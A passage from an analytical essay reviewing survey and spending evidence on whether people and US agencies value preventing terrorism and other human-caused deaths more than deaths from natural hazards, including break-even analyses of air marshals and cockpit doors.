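Drivers also choose their exposure, which is a problem for this explanation. In an earlier article, from 2003, Viscusi and Zeckhauser contrasted terrorism with car accidents and smoking because motorists gain mobility and smokers gain satisfaction in return for the risk, but victims of terrorism gain nothing. If people discount deaths from voluntary risks, they should have discounted traffic deaths too, and placed a higher value on preventing terrorism deaths than traffic deaths.

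Self-interest could explain why terrorism showed no premium over traffic deaths. Nearly everyone travels by road, whereas only people in certain places face much risk from hurricanes or terrorism. A policy that prevents 100 traffic deaths therefore protects a typical respondent more than one that prevents 100 deaths from hurricanes or terrorism. If respondents give traffic deaths more weight for that reason, traffic is a poor baseline, and the comparison may hide a real premium for preventing terrorism deaths.

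The discount reading is the simplest explanation of the numbers, but the survey can't establish it. A cleaner test would compare hazards whose victims have the same amount of choice, such as a bomb and an earthquake that threaten the same school.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Robinson and colleagues suggested that the value of preventing a death might be doubled for terrorism, from $6.5 million to $13 million in 2008 dollars. They derived the $6.5 million from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. They based the doubling on 15 surveys of how people's feelings about a risk affect the value of reducing it, of which only Viscusi's was about terrorism.

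Twelve of the 15 surveys were about the qualities of a risk, such as how much people dread it or how well they think they can control it. Swedes valued a reduction in risk twice as highly for air travel as for taxi travel. British respondents in 1995 valued preventing rail deaths 50% more than preventing road deaths. In Taiwan, people valued reductions in cancer risk a third more highly than reductions in the risk of other diseases. Two American studies found little or no difference between cancer and car accidents, but another found that people valued preventing cancer deaths up to three times as highly.

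Two surveys gave much larger ratios. Japanese respondents valued preventing a death from a nuclear disaster 60 times as highly as preventing a death from the routine pollution of fossil-fuel power stations. In a small British study, the ratio was 5.8 for fires in public places and 8.7 for rail accidents, both compared with pedestrian accidents. Robinson and colleagues excluded these results because they suspected that respondents had not properly considered how much each risk would fall. In the Japanese survey, people apparently thought about how terrible a nuclear disaster would be and ignored how unlikely it was. Without those two studies, Robinson and colleagues put the highest ratios at around two, although some comparisons in two of the remaining studies gave ratios between two and three.

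The other three surveys were about ambiguity, meaning doubt about the probability itself. In Nevada, doubling the ambiguity of the risk from transporting nuclear waste raised the compensation people wanted by about 75%. For food poisoning, ambiguity raised values by a factor of 1.3 to 2, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. The third survey found only a small effect.

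The factor of two is therefore near the top of the ratios that remain after outliers are removed. It is not an average, and it does not come from a study of terrorism. The one survey in the collection that covered terrorism found that people valued preventing terrorism deaths and traffic deaths about equally. Robinson and colleagues describe the increase as "perhaps by a factor of two at most" and call for more research.

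Their reasoning also doesn't depend much on human causation. People have as little control over an earthquake as over a bomb, and they can dread drowning in a flood. Ambiguity is more closely tied to human intent, because attackers choose their targets strategically, which makes the probability of an attack hard to estimate. But people living below a poorly studied volcano don't know their odds either, so by the same reasoning the value placed on their lives should get a similar uplift. Robinson and colleagues also compared terrorism with accidents at work, most of which people also cause. Even a well-measured factor of two would therefore not show that people pay more to prevent human-caused deaths than natural ones.

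One of the 15 surveys did look at blame. It asked 1,013 Americans to choose between pairs of life-saving programmes, such as smoking education and air pollution control, and to rate them on attributes including blame, seriousness, fairness of funding and personal impact. Doubling one of these ratings changed a programme's value by between 5% and 150%. This range is too wide, and covers too many attributes, to give a useful figure for blame alone.

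### What would households pay to protect an airliner?

In most of these surveys, people choose between preventing one set of deaths and another, or compare small reductions in risk. Smith, Mansfield and Clayton (2009), in *Valuing a Homeland Security Policy*, instead valued countermeasures against terrorists' shoulder-mounted missiles. Households were willing to pay $100 to $200 to prevent a missile attack on a commercial airliner.

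The United States then had roughly 115 million households, so payments of $100 to $200 per household would total between $11.5 billion and $23 billion. At $6.5 million per statistical life, saving lives would justify that expense only if the countermeasures prevented between about 1,800 and 3,500 deaths, many more than one airliner carries. Respondents may have expected several attacks. They may also have wanted to avoid the fear and disruption even one would cause, or, like the museum visitors who gave money for dolphins, they may have named an amount that seemed respectable for a good cause.

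We can't tell from this payment whether people pay more to prevent deaths when humans cause them, because we have no comparable figure for preventing an equally deadly natural event, such as a bird strike that brings down an airliner. The payment does suggest that willingness to pay for counterterrorism reflects much more than the expected number of deaths.

### Comparing one kind of murder with another

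Researchers can also test what drives the valuations by comparing deaths that are all intentional but differ in other ways. Dalafave and Viscusi (2024), in *Errata*, give corrected results from a survey in which Americans chose between preventing deaths from mass shootings and preventing deaths from other gun homicides. Both involve murder, but mass shootings attract far more publicity and, presumably, more dread.

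| Mass shooting deaths prevented | Other gun homicide deaths prevented | Chose mass shootings | Equally good | Chose other homicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 23% | 53% | 24% |
| 30 | 20 | 55% | 16% | 28% |
| 20 | 30 | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| 50 | 20 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 20 | 50 | 26% | 11% | 63% |

When both policies would prevent 20 deaths, about half of respondents thought them equally good and the rest split almost evenly between the two. When one policy would prevent more deaths than the other, support shifted towards it, by a similar amount whichever policy it was. On average, respondents placed no extra value on preventing the more dramatic kind of murder.

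Respondents who believed that mass shootings were a greater threat than other gun homicides, both to themselves and to the public, were an exception. They chose as if each policy against mass shootings would prevent 37.5% more deaths than the survey stated. Some apparent dread may therefore be a belief about how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks the survey understates a danger will choose to reduce it even if she values all victims equally.

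The table also gives a reason for caution about surveys of this kind. About a quarter of respondents preferred preventing 20 mass shooting deaths to preventing 30 other deaths, and the share was the same when the alternative would prevent 50. A slightly larger minority preferred preventing 20 other homicides to preventing 30 or 50 mass shooting deaths. Many of these people were probably ignoring the numbers and picking the cause that sounded worse to them. Some may really value one kind of victim more than two and a half times as highly as the other, but if such strong preferences were the whole explanation, each minority should have been smaller when the alternative would save 50 people instead of 30.

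In a 2021 survey, respondents consistently valued preventing mass shootings more than preventing attacks by international terrorists. The difference stayed fairly stable after the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about their own risk. So people can value preventing two kinds of deliberate killing differently, and intent can't raise that value by the same factor for every murder.

Together, these results don't reliably show that murder in general counts for more than a road death. That would follow if mass shootings count for more than terrorism, terrorism counts for as much as traffic, and other gun homicides count for as much as mass shootings. But the survey on terrorism and traffic and the one on terrorism and mass shootings were about 15 years apart, and American fears had probably shifted towards gunmen at home in that time.

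### Did a rail disaster make rail deaths count for more?

Two British studies provide a good test of whether people place a higher value on preventing deaths caused by negligence. In late 1998, researchers asked people to compare preventing road deaths with preventing deaths in rail accidents, fires at home and fires in public places. In October 1999, a crash at Ladbroke Grove, near London's Paddington station, killed 29 passengers and two train drivers. The researchers repeated the study in early 2000 and deliberately included more people who regularly travelled by train. If anger or horror at a recent crash raises the value people place on preventing a death, the effect should have appeared in the second study.

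Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Dread risks*, call it "rather counter-intuitive" that people in this research valued preventing deaths from rail accidents and public fires less than preventing deaths on the road. Robinson and colleagues instead summarise the same research as showing values at most 20% higher than for roads. By either account, the values were nowhere near double those for roads, even though rail passengers have no control over the train and can usually blame the railway when it crashes.

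Chilton and colleagues suspected that rail deaths did arouse more dread, but that people also cared less about risks that were already very small. They tested this with 157 people in Newcastle, Norwich and Edinburgh at the end of 2003, asking each question first with the causes hidden and then with them named.

The dread factor is a person's trade-off between two risks when she knows their causes, divided by her trade-off when she doesn't. Suppose a woman who hasn't been told the causes thinks a rise of 10 in 50 million in one risk is as bad as the same rise in another. She then learns that the first risk is rail accidents and the second is accidents to pedestrians, and now thinks a rise of 10 in 50 million in the rail risk is as bad as a rise of 30 in 50 million in the pedestrian risk. Her trade-off has moved from 10/10 to 30/10, so her dread factor for rail is 3. The probabilities are the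 same in both rounds, so the change must come from learning the causes.

In this study, "dread" is an unusually broad term that covers everything about a cause of death except its probability, including pain, lack of control, responsibility and blame. If people would pay more to prevent deaths for which somebody was culpable, the extra amount would be part of the dread factor.

| Cause of death | Average annual risk in Britain, per 50 million people | Dread factor (pedestrian accident = 1) |
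|---|---|---|
| Rail accident | 40 | 8.65 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.80 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.88 |
| Car accident (driver or passenger) | 1,400 | 1.40 to 1.67 |
| Accident at a hazardous production plant | 250 | 1.53 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.45 |
| Accident to a pedestrian | 800 | 1.00 |
| Accident at home | 2,000 | 0.81 |

Murder is missing from the table because the researchers used it as the standard of comparison in their questions, but they report that people dreaded it more than any other cause. That is some evidence that intent matters. But accidents at hazardous plants, the closest thing in the study to deaths from industrial negligence, had a slightly lower dread factor than drowning, which often involves no culprit. Either blame for a negligent company had little effect on dread, or something about drowning outweighed it.

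The high factors for rail accidents and public fires are sensitive to a few extreme answers. For rail, the ordinary average of everyone's dread factors was 14,532, but dropping the four highest and four lowest answers reduced it to 185. The median was 3.1. The 8.65 in the table is a geometric mean, which averages ratios by multiplying them and taking a root. This is a sound choice because it gives 1 for a pair of people whose factors are 2 and 0.5. Using the median instead would suggest that people dread rail accidents about three times as much as pedestrian accidents, not nearly nine times.

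There is also some doubt about how people understood the task. Of the 145 people who gave usable answers, 112 tried to some extent to make the two risks equal instead of keeping the total low. If one risk is 400 and the other is 10, a person who takes this rule to the extreme would find a rise of 10 in the larger risk as bad as a rise of 400 in the smaller one. Chilton and colleagues argue that this doesn't distort the ratio as long as each person uses the same rule in both rounds, because the effect then cancels out. In follow-up interviews, 12 of 13 people described doing so. This is a reasonable defence of the dread factors, but it gives little reason to trust surveys that ask such questions only once.

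### How rarity can cancel dread

To see how dread and rarity might combine, Chilton and colleagues fitted a simple equation in which the value of a statistical life depends on the existing risk and the dread factor. Before the Ladbroke Grove crash, it predicts almost the same value for car and rail deaths, though the car value comes mostly from the size of the risk and the rail value almost entirely from dread. For car accidents it predicts £1.36 million, with £1.11 million from the size of the risk and £0.25 million from dread. For rail accidents it predicts £1.33 million, with £0.03 million from the size of the risk and £1.30 million from dread.

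The researchers offered these figures only as an illustration. They had estimates for only a few causes, from different samples and years. The equation also predicts a much higher value for public fires than for roads, although the surveys found a lower value for fires.

The general idea could still explain Viscusi's pattern. Terrorism is rare but dreaded, and traffic accidents are common but not especially dreaded, so people could easily value preventing deaths from the two equally. Natural disasters are also rare, but if people dread them less than terrorism, that dread would not offset their rarity, and people would value preventing these deaths least. Drowning fits this account because it is rare and only mildly dreaded, and the equation gives it the lowest value of all, £0.36 million.

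This explanation could be true even if nobody held a principle about blame or thought that disaster victims should have moved. But it is hard to see why a government should adopt the resulting valuations. Preventing ten deaths from a rare hazard saves as many people as preventing ten from a common one. If people discount rare hazards merely because they are rare, a premium that offsets the discount isn't good evidence that the dreaded deaths are worse.

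### Responsibility and scale on the railways

Two later British surveys, one face to face and one online, tested the effect of responsibility more directly by covering only rail accidents. Respondents placed a higher value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the railway than on preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's irresponsible behaviour. The difference was smaller when the irresponsible victim was a child. The two surveys' results agreed closely, which is reassuring because answers to such questions can depend heavily on how researchers ask them.

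This is evidence that responsibility affects valuations, and the ways of dying are much more alike here than in a comparison of terrorism and hurricanes. But the difference for children suggests that people were mainly reacting to the victim's fault. A child who wanders onto the track is less to blame than an adult, while the railway's share of the blame may be the same in both cases. If people were mostly angry with negligent railways, the victim's age would matter less. The disaster discount and this rail premium may therefore both come from a reluctance to spend money protecting people from risks they brought on themselves.

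Respondents did not value preventing a death in an accident with several victims significantly more than preventing a single death, and the 1995 British study also found that the number of victims did not raise the value. This weakens another popular explanation for the value people place on preventing terrorism, which is that they find ten deaths in one place worse than ten deaths in ten places. The results don't rule out an effect when hundreds or thousands of people die, since rail accidents in Britain rarely kill more than a few dozen.

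### Fires and drowning in Sweden

Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues compared traffic accidents, fires and drowning in *Value of statistical life and cause of accident* (2010), a mail survey of 5,000 Swedes. Respondents chose whether to make safety investments that varied in the type of accident, the cost, the size of the risk reduction and the initial risk. The value of a statistical life was about one-third lower for fires and drowning than for traffic accidents.

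Respondents worried more about traffic accidents, but that alone could not explain the gap. Fires and drowning did not differ significantly from each other. People cause most fatal fires, for example by dropping a cigarette, while many drownings are due more to cold water and currents than to people. If human causation mattered much in itself, fires should have ranked higher than drowning. But victims of house fires sometimes start the fires themselves, and if respondents blamed them, that could hide a small premium for preventing human-caused deaths.

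The Swedish value for preventing a traffic death is about 1.5 times the value for preventing a drowning, and Viscusi's weight for traffic deaths is 1.6 times his weight for natural disaster deaths. These similar ratios are weak support for a premium on human causation, because the Swedish value for traffic deaths is also about 1.5 times the value for fire deaths, and fires are mostly human-caused. Road deaths seem to get a high value for some other reason, perhaps because nearly everyone can imagine dying in a car.

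The table below gives the main comparisons. Only the first sets a deliberately human-caused death against a natural one.

| Study | Comparison | Ratio | What the researchers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi | Terrorism / natural disasters | Almost 2 (1.2 to 2.0 by type of respondent) | Number of deaths, cost, beliefs about own risk |
| Viscusi | Terrorism / traffic | About 1 | Number of deaths, cost, beliefs about own risk |
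| Robinson and colleagues | Dreaded or ambiguous risks / ordinary ones | 2 at most | Varies across the 15 surveys |
| Dalafave and Viscusi | Mass shootings / other gun homicides | About 1 | Number of deaths, intent |
| British studies of 1998 and 2000 | Rail accidents and public fires / roads | Below 1, or at most 1.2 | Number of deaths |
| Chilton and colleagues | Rail accidents / pedestrian accidents, dread only | 8.65 (median 3.1) | Each person's own level of risk |
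| Chilton and colleagues | Hazardous plant accidents / drowning, dread only | 0.8 | Each person's own level of risk |
| British rail surveys | Railway's failure / adult victim's irresponsibility | Above 1 | Type of accident |
| *Value of statistical life and cause of accident* | Fires or drowning / traffic | About 0.67 | Cost, initial risk, size of risk reduction |

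## Do governments spend more per life on human-caused hazards?

Well-known comparisons of public spending rarely set a human-caused hazard against a natural one, so they are poor evidence that governments pay a premium to prevent human-caused deaths. By one estimate, US air marshals cost about $180 million for each life they save, whereas a 1984 rule on seat belts and air bags cost about $100,000 per life. This gap is far larger than the factor of two that a survey found between terrorism and natural disasters, but people cause both car crashes and the attacks that air marshals are meant to prevent.

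### What does it cost to save a life?

The cost per life saved is a programme's annual cost divided by the number of deaths it prevents each year. The cost is usually easy to find. For a common hazard such as road accidents, researchers can estimate the deaths prevented by comparing accident records before and after a change. A rare hazard leaves few records, so analysts have to guess how many people would die without the programme and what share of those deaths it prevents, then multiply the two.

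Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, did this for two responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hardened cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, cost about $900 million a year, including the value of the seats that airlines gave up. They assumed that, without the new security, terrorists would repeat the attacks once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year.

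They also assumed that intelligence work and airport screening would stop half of all hijackings. Cockpit doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, if aboard, would each stop a third of the rest, or 16.67% of the total. Stewart and Mueller put the chance of marshals being aboard at 10%, which reduces the marshals' share to 1.67%. On these assumptions, the doors save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each, and the marshals save five at $180 million each. US agencies typically accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

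The rate of attacks is the weakest of these assumptions. Hijackers killed nobody in the United States in the years just before 2001, so an analyst who regarded the 2001 attacks as a freak event might expect almost no deaths, which would make the cost per life saved extremely high. The table shows how the results change with the assumed rate.

| Assumed rate of attacks like those of 2001 | Deaths per year without new security | Cost per life, cockpit doors | Cost per life, air marshals |
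|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 3,000 | $80,000 | $18 million |
| One every 10 years | 300 | $800,000 | $180 million |
| One every 100 years | 30 | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

The doors pass and the marshals fail in every row, so even a large error in the attack rate would not change either result. The dollar figures are much less reliable. The Mershon Center, an institute at Ohio State University where Mueller works, reports that a later book by the same two researchers puts the marshals' risk reduction at 0.2%. If the other 2008 assumptions stayed the same, that would raise the cost per life from $180 million to $1.5 billion.

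### How many attacks must a measure stop?

*The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* notes that security rules have largely escaped the benefit-cost analysis that is routine for transport and environmental rules, and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses break-even analysis instead. This lets officials avoid guessing the attack rate. They calculate how frequent attacks would have to be for a measure's benefits to cover its cost, then judge whether attacks are likely to be that frequent.

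*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) gives the net benefit of a security measure as p × L × R − C. Here p is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without any security, L is the loss from each attack, R is the share of attacks that the measure prevents, and C is its annual cost. The measure breaks even when p = C/(L × R).

For air marshals, R can be calculated from 1,000 hypothetical attempts to hijack an airliner and crash it into a building. Stewart and Mueller assume that each of eleven layers of security before boarding stops 10% of the attempts that reach it, which leaves 314. Resistance by passengers and crew, the hardened cockpit door and the occasional police officer on board reduce these to 66. Marshals are on 10% of the planes and stop every hijacking they meet, so they prevent six or seven of the 66. R is therefore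 about 0.6%, which Stewart and Mueller round up to 1%. By 2013, they put the marshals' annual cost at $1.2 billion and the loss from a successful attack at $50 billion. The break-even rate is $1.2 billion/($50 billion × 0.01), or 2.4 attacks a year. Without the rounding, it would be four.

Secondary barriers are cheaper and much more cost-effective. A secondary barrier is a lightweight gate that blocks the way to the cockpit when the crew open the door in flight. If it stops three-quarters of the 66 remaining hijackings, R is 5%. Fitting all US airliners would cost $13.5 million a year, so the barriers would break even if there were about one attack every 200 years. The marshals would break even only if attacks were over 400 times as frequent, although both measures protect the same passengers from the same terrorists.

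The $50 billion loss is a rough middle figure between $10 billion, for an attack like the one on the Pentagon, and $100 billion, for an attack by a single plane like those on the World Trade Center. But the marshals look expensive even on generous assumptions. If each attack cost $200 billion and marshals prevented 2% of attacks, there would have to be an attack about every three years without marshals for them to break even.

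Counting each death double would not justify the cost of air marshals either. Stewart and Mueller put the total loss from the 2001 attacks at up to $200 billion, of which deaths account for about $20 billion. Most of the rest is indirect harm to the economy. If deaths make up a similar tenth of a $50 billion loss, doubling their value raises the loss to $55 billion, and the break-even rate falls from 2.4 attacks a year to 2.2.

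### Was the rise in counterterrorism spending worth it?

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) applied the same method to the whole increase in US domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001. They put the increase at $75 billion a year in 2010 dollars: $50 billion for federal homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for states and cities. They left out private spending and the time passengers lose in queues.

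They assumed that the new spending prevented half of all attacks, and that earlier security and a more watchful public prevented another 45%, leaving 5% to succeed. The third column of the table gives their break-even rates. The last column gives 5% of those rates, which is how many attacks Americans would still suffer if the spending only just paid for itself.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Break-even attacks per year without any security | Attacks that would still succeed |
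|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 | 75 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 | 15 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 | 3 every 2 years |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 | 1 every 27 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 | 1 every 130 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 | 1 every 670 years |

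The record rules out the first three rows. Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States in the twelve years after September 2001, which killed 19 people. Attacks on the scale of the Boston bombing came nowhere near 15 a year. But twelve years without another attack on the scale of 2001 is consistent with one every 27 years, and the record provides almost no evidence about nuclear bombs. If the spending was worthwhile, it was because it prevented very large attacks. Mueller and Stewart think these are too unlikely to justify the money. They may be right, but that is a judgment about terrorists' abilities, which the break-even arithmetic cannot settle.

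The estimates for small attacks are not very stable either. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated that the spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, each doing about $100 million in damage, which is roughly what they estimated the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 would have done. Three years later they put that damage at about $500 million and slightly raised the share of attacks that the spending prevents, which cut the number needed to 300.

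Some counterterrorism spending looks worthwhile by the same method. The FBI spent close to $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that spending reduced the risk by 90%, it would pay for itself by averting one attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, every 60 years.

Mueller and Stewart doubt that security deters many terrorists whom nobody hears about. They argue that there were few plots even in the months after September 2001, before the new measures were in place, and that a determined terrorist who finds one target well guarded can easily choose another. The second point also implies that protection saves nobody if it merely moves an attack elsewhere.

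### Toxins, pyjamas and trains

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams, Pliskin and colleagues, 1995) is the best-known comparison of spending across hazards. Tengs and her colleagues collected published estimates for 587 interventions and adjusted them to make them more comparable. They measured the cost per year of life saved, so preventing a child's death counts for more than preventing an old person's.

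The median intervention cost $42,000 per life-year saved. The median was $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins, which makes toxin control 58 times as expensive as injury prevention. People release most of the toxins that governments regulate, but they also cause most car crashes and house fires, so a premium for human-caused hazards should raise spending on both and can't explain much of the difference. These figures are also the costs of possible interventions, which may differ from what governments choose to spend.

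Stewart and Mueller's 2008 report reprints a list of US safety rules that Viscusi had compiled. The costs per life saved, in 1995 dollars, range from $100,000 for seat belts and air bags to $6.8 trillion for a rule on waste from wood-preserving chemicals, with a ban on asbestos at $131.8 million. None of the rules is about earthquakes, storms or floods. A rule that saves almost nobody has an enormous cost per life however much officials value a life, and presumably none of them thought one was worth $6.8 trillion.

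The same report contains two figures for making children's clothes less flammable. Viscusi's list gives $1 million per life for a ban on flammable sleepwear. The report also quotes Tengs and John Graham's figure of $1.5 million per year of life for regulating the flammability of children's clothing. A child has perhaps 70 years left, so the second figure implies about $100 million per life. The estimates may cover slightly different rules, and analysts often give less weight to later years of life, but the two probably still differ by more than a factor of ten. If estimates differ this much for clothing fires, for which there are accident records, an estimate for terrorism could easily be wrong by more.

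Crashes can lead to spending on safety. After several accidents had killed dozens of people, Congress required certain US railway lines to have positive train control, a train protection system that can stop a train automatically to prevent a collision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rule in 2010 and valued each death prevented at $6 million. It estimated that over 20 years the system would prevent deaths worth $175 million to $269 million and injuries worth $133 million to $204 million. Deaths and injuries made up over 70% of the estimated benefits, so the total was at most about $440 million to $680 million. The agency used the Transportation Department's ordinary value of a life, so its calculation included no premium for rail. Because Congress had already made the system compulsory, it would go ahead even if it cost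 much more than its estimated benefits.

If Britain spent more per life saved on rail than on roads, the difference could simply reflect a low official value for road deaths. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how the Department of Transport settled on £500,000 per death in 1988. The economist who reviewed the evidence for the department thought it supported a value of about £890,000 in 1985 prices, or closer to £1 million in 1987 prices. He recommended £500,000 mainly because the higher figure would have lowered the priority of faster journeys relative to safety. A railway that used the higher figure would have seemed to value its passengers about twice as highly as motorists, even if nobody thought a rail death was worse. These figures don't show what either network actually spent per life.

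### Does the US government count terrorism deaths double?

DHS commissioned Robinson and colleagues' study, but its current guidance does not include the doubling they suggested for terrorism. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, told the department's economists to value a statistical life at $13.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2023, with no exception for terrorism. They took this figure from the Department of Transportation, which uses it for road safety.

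The new figure of $13.2 million is close to Robinson and colleagues' doubled value of $13 million only by coincidence. DHS used $9.6 million before March 2021 and then an interim figure of $10.5 million, which Houser and Sunstein (2021) describe as an adjustment for inflation only. The later rise to $13.2 million followed the Transportation Department's updates for prices and incomes.

A blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says DHS doubled its estimate from $6.5 million to $13 million "for unclear reasons". Those are the two figures in the commissioned study, so the post may be describing a suggestion as official practice. DHS could still have tested a doubled value alongside the standard one for an individual security rule, as agencies often test several values.

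White House guidance from 2003 let agencies adjust the value they place on a life for factors such as whether people took a risk voluntarily. But it noted that an EPA advisory board had found too little evidence for most such adjustments. Adjustments can also cause political trouble. In 2003, EPA valued older people's lives 37% below younger people's in one analysis, then dropped the practice after public criticism. An agency that openly valued flood victims' lives half as much as terrorism victims' might face similar criticism.

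### Terrorism against natural disasters

Wilson and Noy (2023), in *Fifty years of peril*, compared the harm to people from terrorism and natural disasters between 1970 and 2019. They included the 10,331 terrorist attacks and 6,535 disasters, across 178 countries, that killed at least 10 people or injured at least 100. People lost 456 million life-years to the disasters, 24 times the 19 million they lost to terrorism. Nearly 26 million life-years were lost in the 1976 earthquake at Tangshan, China, more than in all the terrorist attacks in the data.

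These totals include injuries and property damage as well as deaths. Each death counts as 92 years minus the country's median age, so a death in a country with a median age of 30 counts as 62 life-years. An injury counts as 0.162 life-years, based on a 5.4% loss of welfare for three years. Wilson and Noy convert property damage into life-years by dividing it by income per person and adjusting for time not spent working. Dividing by income keeps damage in rich countries from dominating the totals.

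To show that spending follows a different pattern, Wilson and Noy cite an estimate that the United States spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism between 2002 and 2017. The government's Hazard Mitigation Grant Program made $15 billion available in the 30 years to 2021. Counterterrorism spending therefore averaged $175 billion a year, 350 times the grant program's $0.5 billion. Without emergency and overseas operations, which account for 60% of the counterterrorism total, the ratio falls to 140.

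Even 140 is probably far too high, because it comes from comparing nearly all counterterrorism spending with a single grant programme. The $15 billion leaves out levees and dams that other agencies build, and the extra cost of earthquake-resistant buildings, which their owners mostly pay. The comparison also combines global losses with American spending. Much of the loss from disasters was in China and India, which the US grants don't protect, and in 20 of the 178 countries terrorism did more harm than disasters.

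A fair comparison would measure how many lives an extra $1 million would save from each hazard, and a large difference in past losses doesn't show that. Wilson and Noy acknowledge that terrorism may have killed relatively few people because governments spent so much on stopping it, and they do not recommend cutting that spending. Governments might also have no affordable way to prevent some of the deaths from a great earthquake.

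### Does high spending mean high value?

Even a real difference in cost per life would not show that officials value some lives more than others. Legislators can force an agency to act whatever its economists calculate, as Congress did with train control. Lobbying can have the same effect. Pilots' associations, for example, called for doubling the budget for training pilots to carry guns on the flight deck. That programme is cheap, but an industry or union can lobby just as hard for an expensive one.

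Liability probably matters as well. A chemical company may have to compensate people it poisons, which gives it a financial reason to prevent those deaths, whereas no one is liable for causing a natural earthquake. If courts make those who could have prevented human-caused deaths pay for them, spending on those hazards will rise even if the public does not care whether a death has a human or natural cause.

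Governments may also misjudge the risk. In 2010, a committee of the US National Research Council called DHS's methods for natural hazards "near state of the art" but found none of its methods for terrorism adequate for making decisions. Mueller and Stewart describe a DHS system that scored possible targets out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target scoring 80 and 0 would rank above one scoring 55 and 20, even though the first had no chance of being attacked. Multiplying probability by loss, as in the break-even formula, would give the first target no priority.

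Human causation might contribute to such errors. Mueller and Stewart cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on the bad outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. If a murderous plot arouses stronger emotions than a flood, officials will face more pressure to prevent it. Human causation would then raise spending by distorting people's sense of the odds, and a better-informed public would want to spend less.

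Some technology is expensive per life saved because nobody can buy it in small amounts. A train control system, for example, has to cover a whole line, including stretches where crashes are unlikely. This doesn't justify the cost of air marshals, because the government can hire as many or as few as it likes. Stewart and Mueller considered a plan that added secondary barriers, doubled the budget for armed pilots and cut funding for marshals by three-quarters. Keeping full funding for marshals under that plan would cost another $900 million a year and prevent only an extra 0.1% of attacks. If each attack cost $50 billion, there would have to be 18 attacks a year for the extra $900 million to break even.

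Governments spend much of their money for natural hazards after the event, so their prevention budgets understate what they are willing to spend. Most Americans in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's survey supported government relief for disaster victims. A government that builds a cheap levee and then pays to rebuild the town may spend more on floods than its prevention budget suggests, although relief can't bring back people who drowned. A low prevention budget could therefore reflect poor planning or a preference for visible help rather than a judgment that flood deaths matter less.

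Cause could still account for a small part of these gaps. But air marshals cost $180 million per life saved, about 14 times even Robinson and colleagues' doubled value of $13 million. Cockpit doors cost $800,000 per life saved, so they were worth the money even at the original value of $6.5 million. Counting only the value of the lives saved, doubling that value would change decisions only about measures that cost between $6.5 million and $13 million per life.

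## Can the extra spending be justified without appeal to who caused the death?

Someone who cares only about outcomes can still have reason to pay more to prevent a bombing than a landslide that would kill as many people. The bombing may do more harm besides the deaths, or stopping it may prevent later attacks. But these reasons apply to only some human-caused hazards, and the first applies just as well to earthquakes.

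### The bathtub dispute

Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States from late 2001 to 2017, excluding the 11 September attacks. By comparison, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs in 2011. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), use comparisons like this to argue that governments should generally spend their limited funds on the hazards that do the most damage.

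Several commentators call comparing deaths from terrorism with deaths in bathtubs "the bathtub fallacy". In Bloomberg View's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is*, the journalist Justin Fox objected that terrorists set out to spread terror, that bathtubs are useful, and that past averages are a poor guide to a hazard that occasionally kills thousands. Other critics add that terrorists look for weak defences, so the death toll may be low only because the defences work.

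Anderson (2017), a law professor, points out in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism* that Fox's objections are all about consequences. Anderson thinks most people also see an intrinsic moral difference between terrorism and accidents, but people who disagree about that can still agree to count the harms. He accepts that counterterrorism might cost more than it is worth, but he objects that people who compare average death tolls stop before weighing the costs and benefits.

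Mueller and Stewart agree that the comparison is "only a first cut" and that a full analysis has to include fear and economic losses. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large those other harms are.

### How much harm does an attack do besides the deaths?

After the attacks of September 2001, air travel took more than three years to recover, and hundreds of people died because they drove instead of flying. Law & Liberty's *Do We Spend Too Much on Preventing Terrorism?* argues that governments should count such losses even if the fear behind them is irrational. Anyone who cares only about outcomes must agree, because a traveller's death on the road is just as bad if she chose to drive out of an exaggerated fear of flying.

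Mueller and Stewart estimated these indirect harms for several events, in 2017 dollars:

| Event | Deaths | Cost of lives lost | Indirect and social costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| London bombings, 2005 | 52 | $400 million | $4.5 billion |
| Orlando nightclub shooting, 2016 | 49 | $370 million | $50 million |
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | 13 | $98 million | $15 million |
| Bathtub drownings in the US, 2011 | 431 | $3.25 billion | $431 million |

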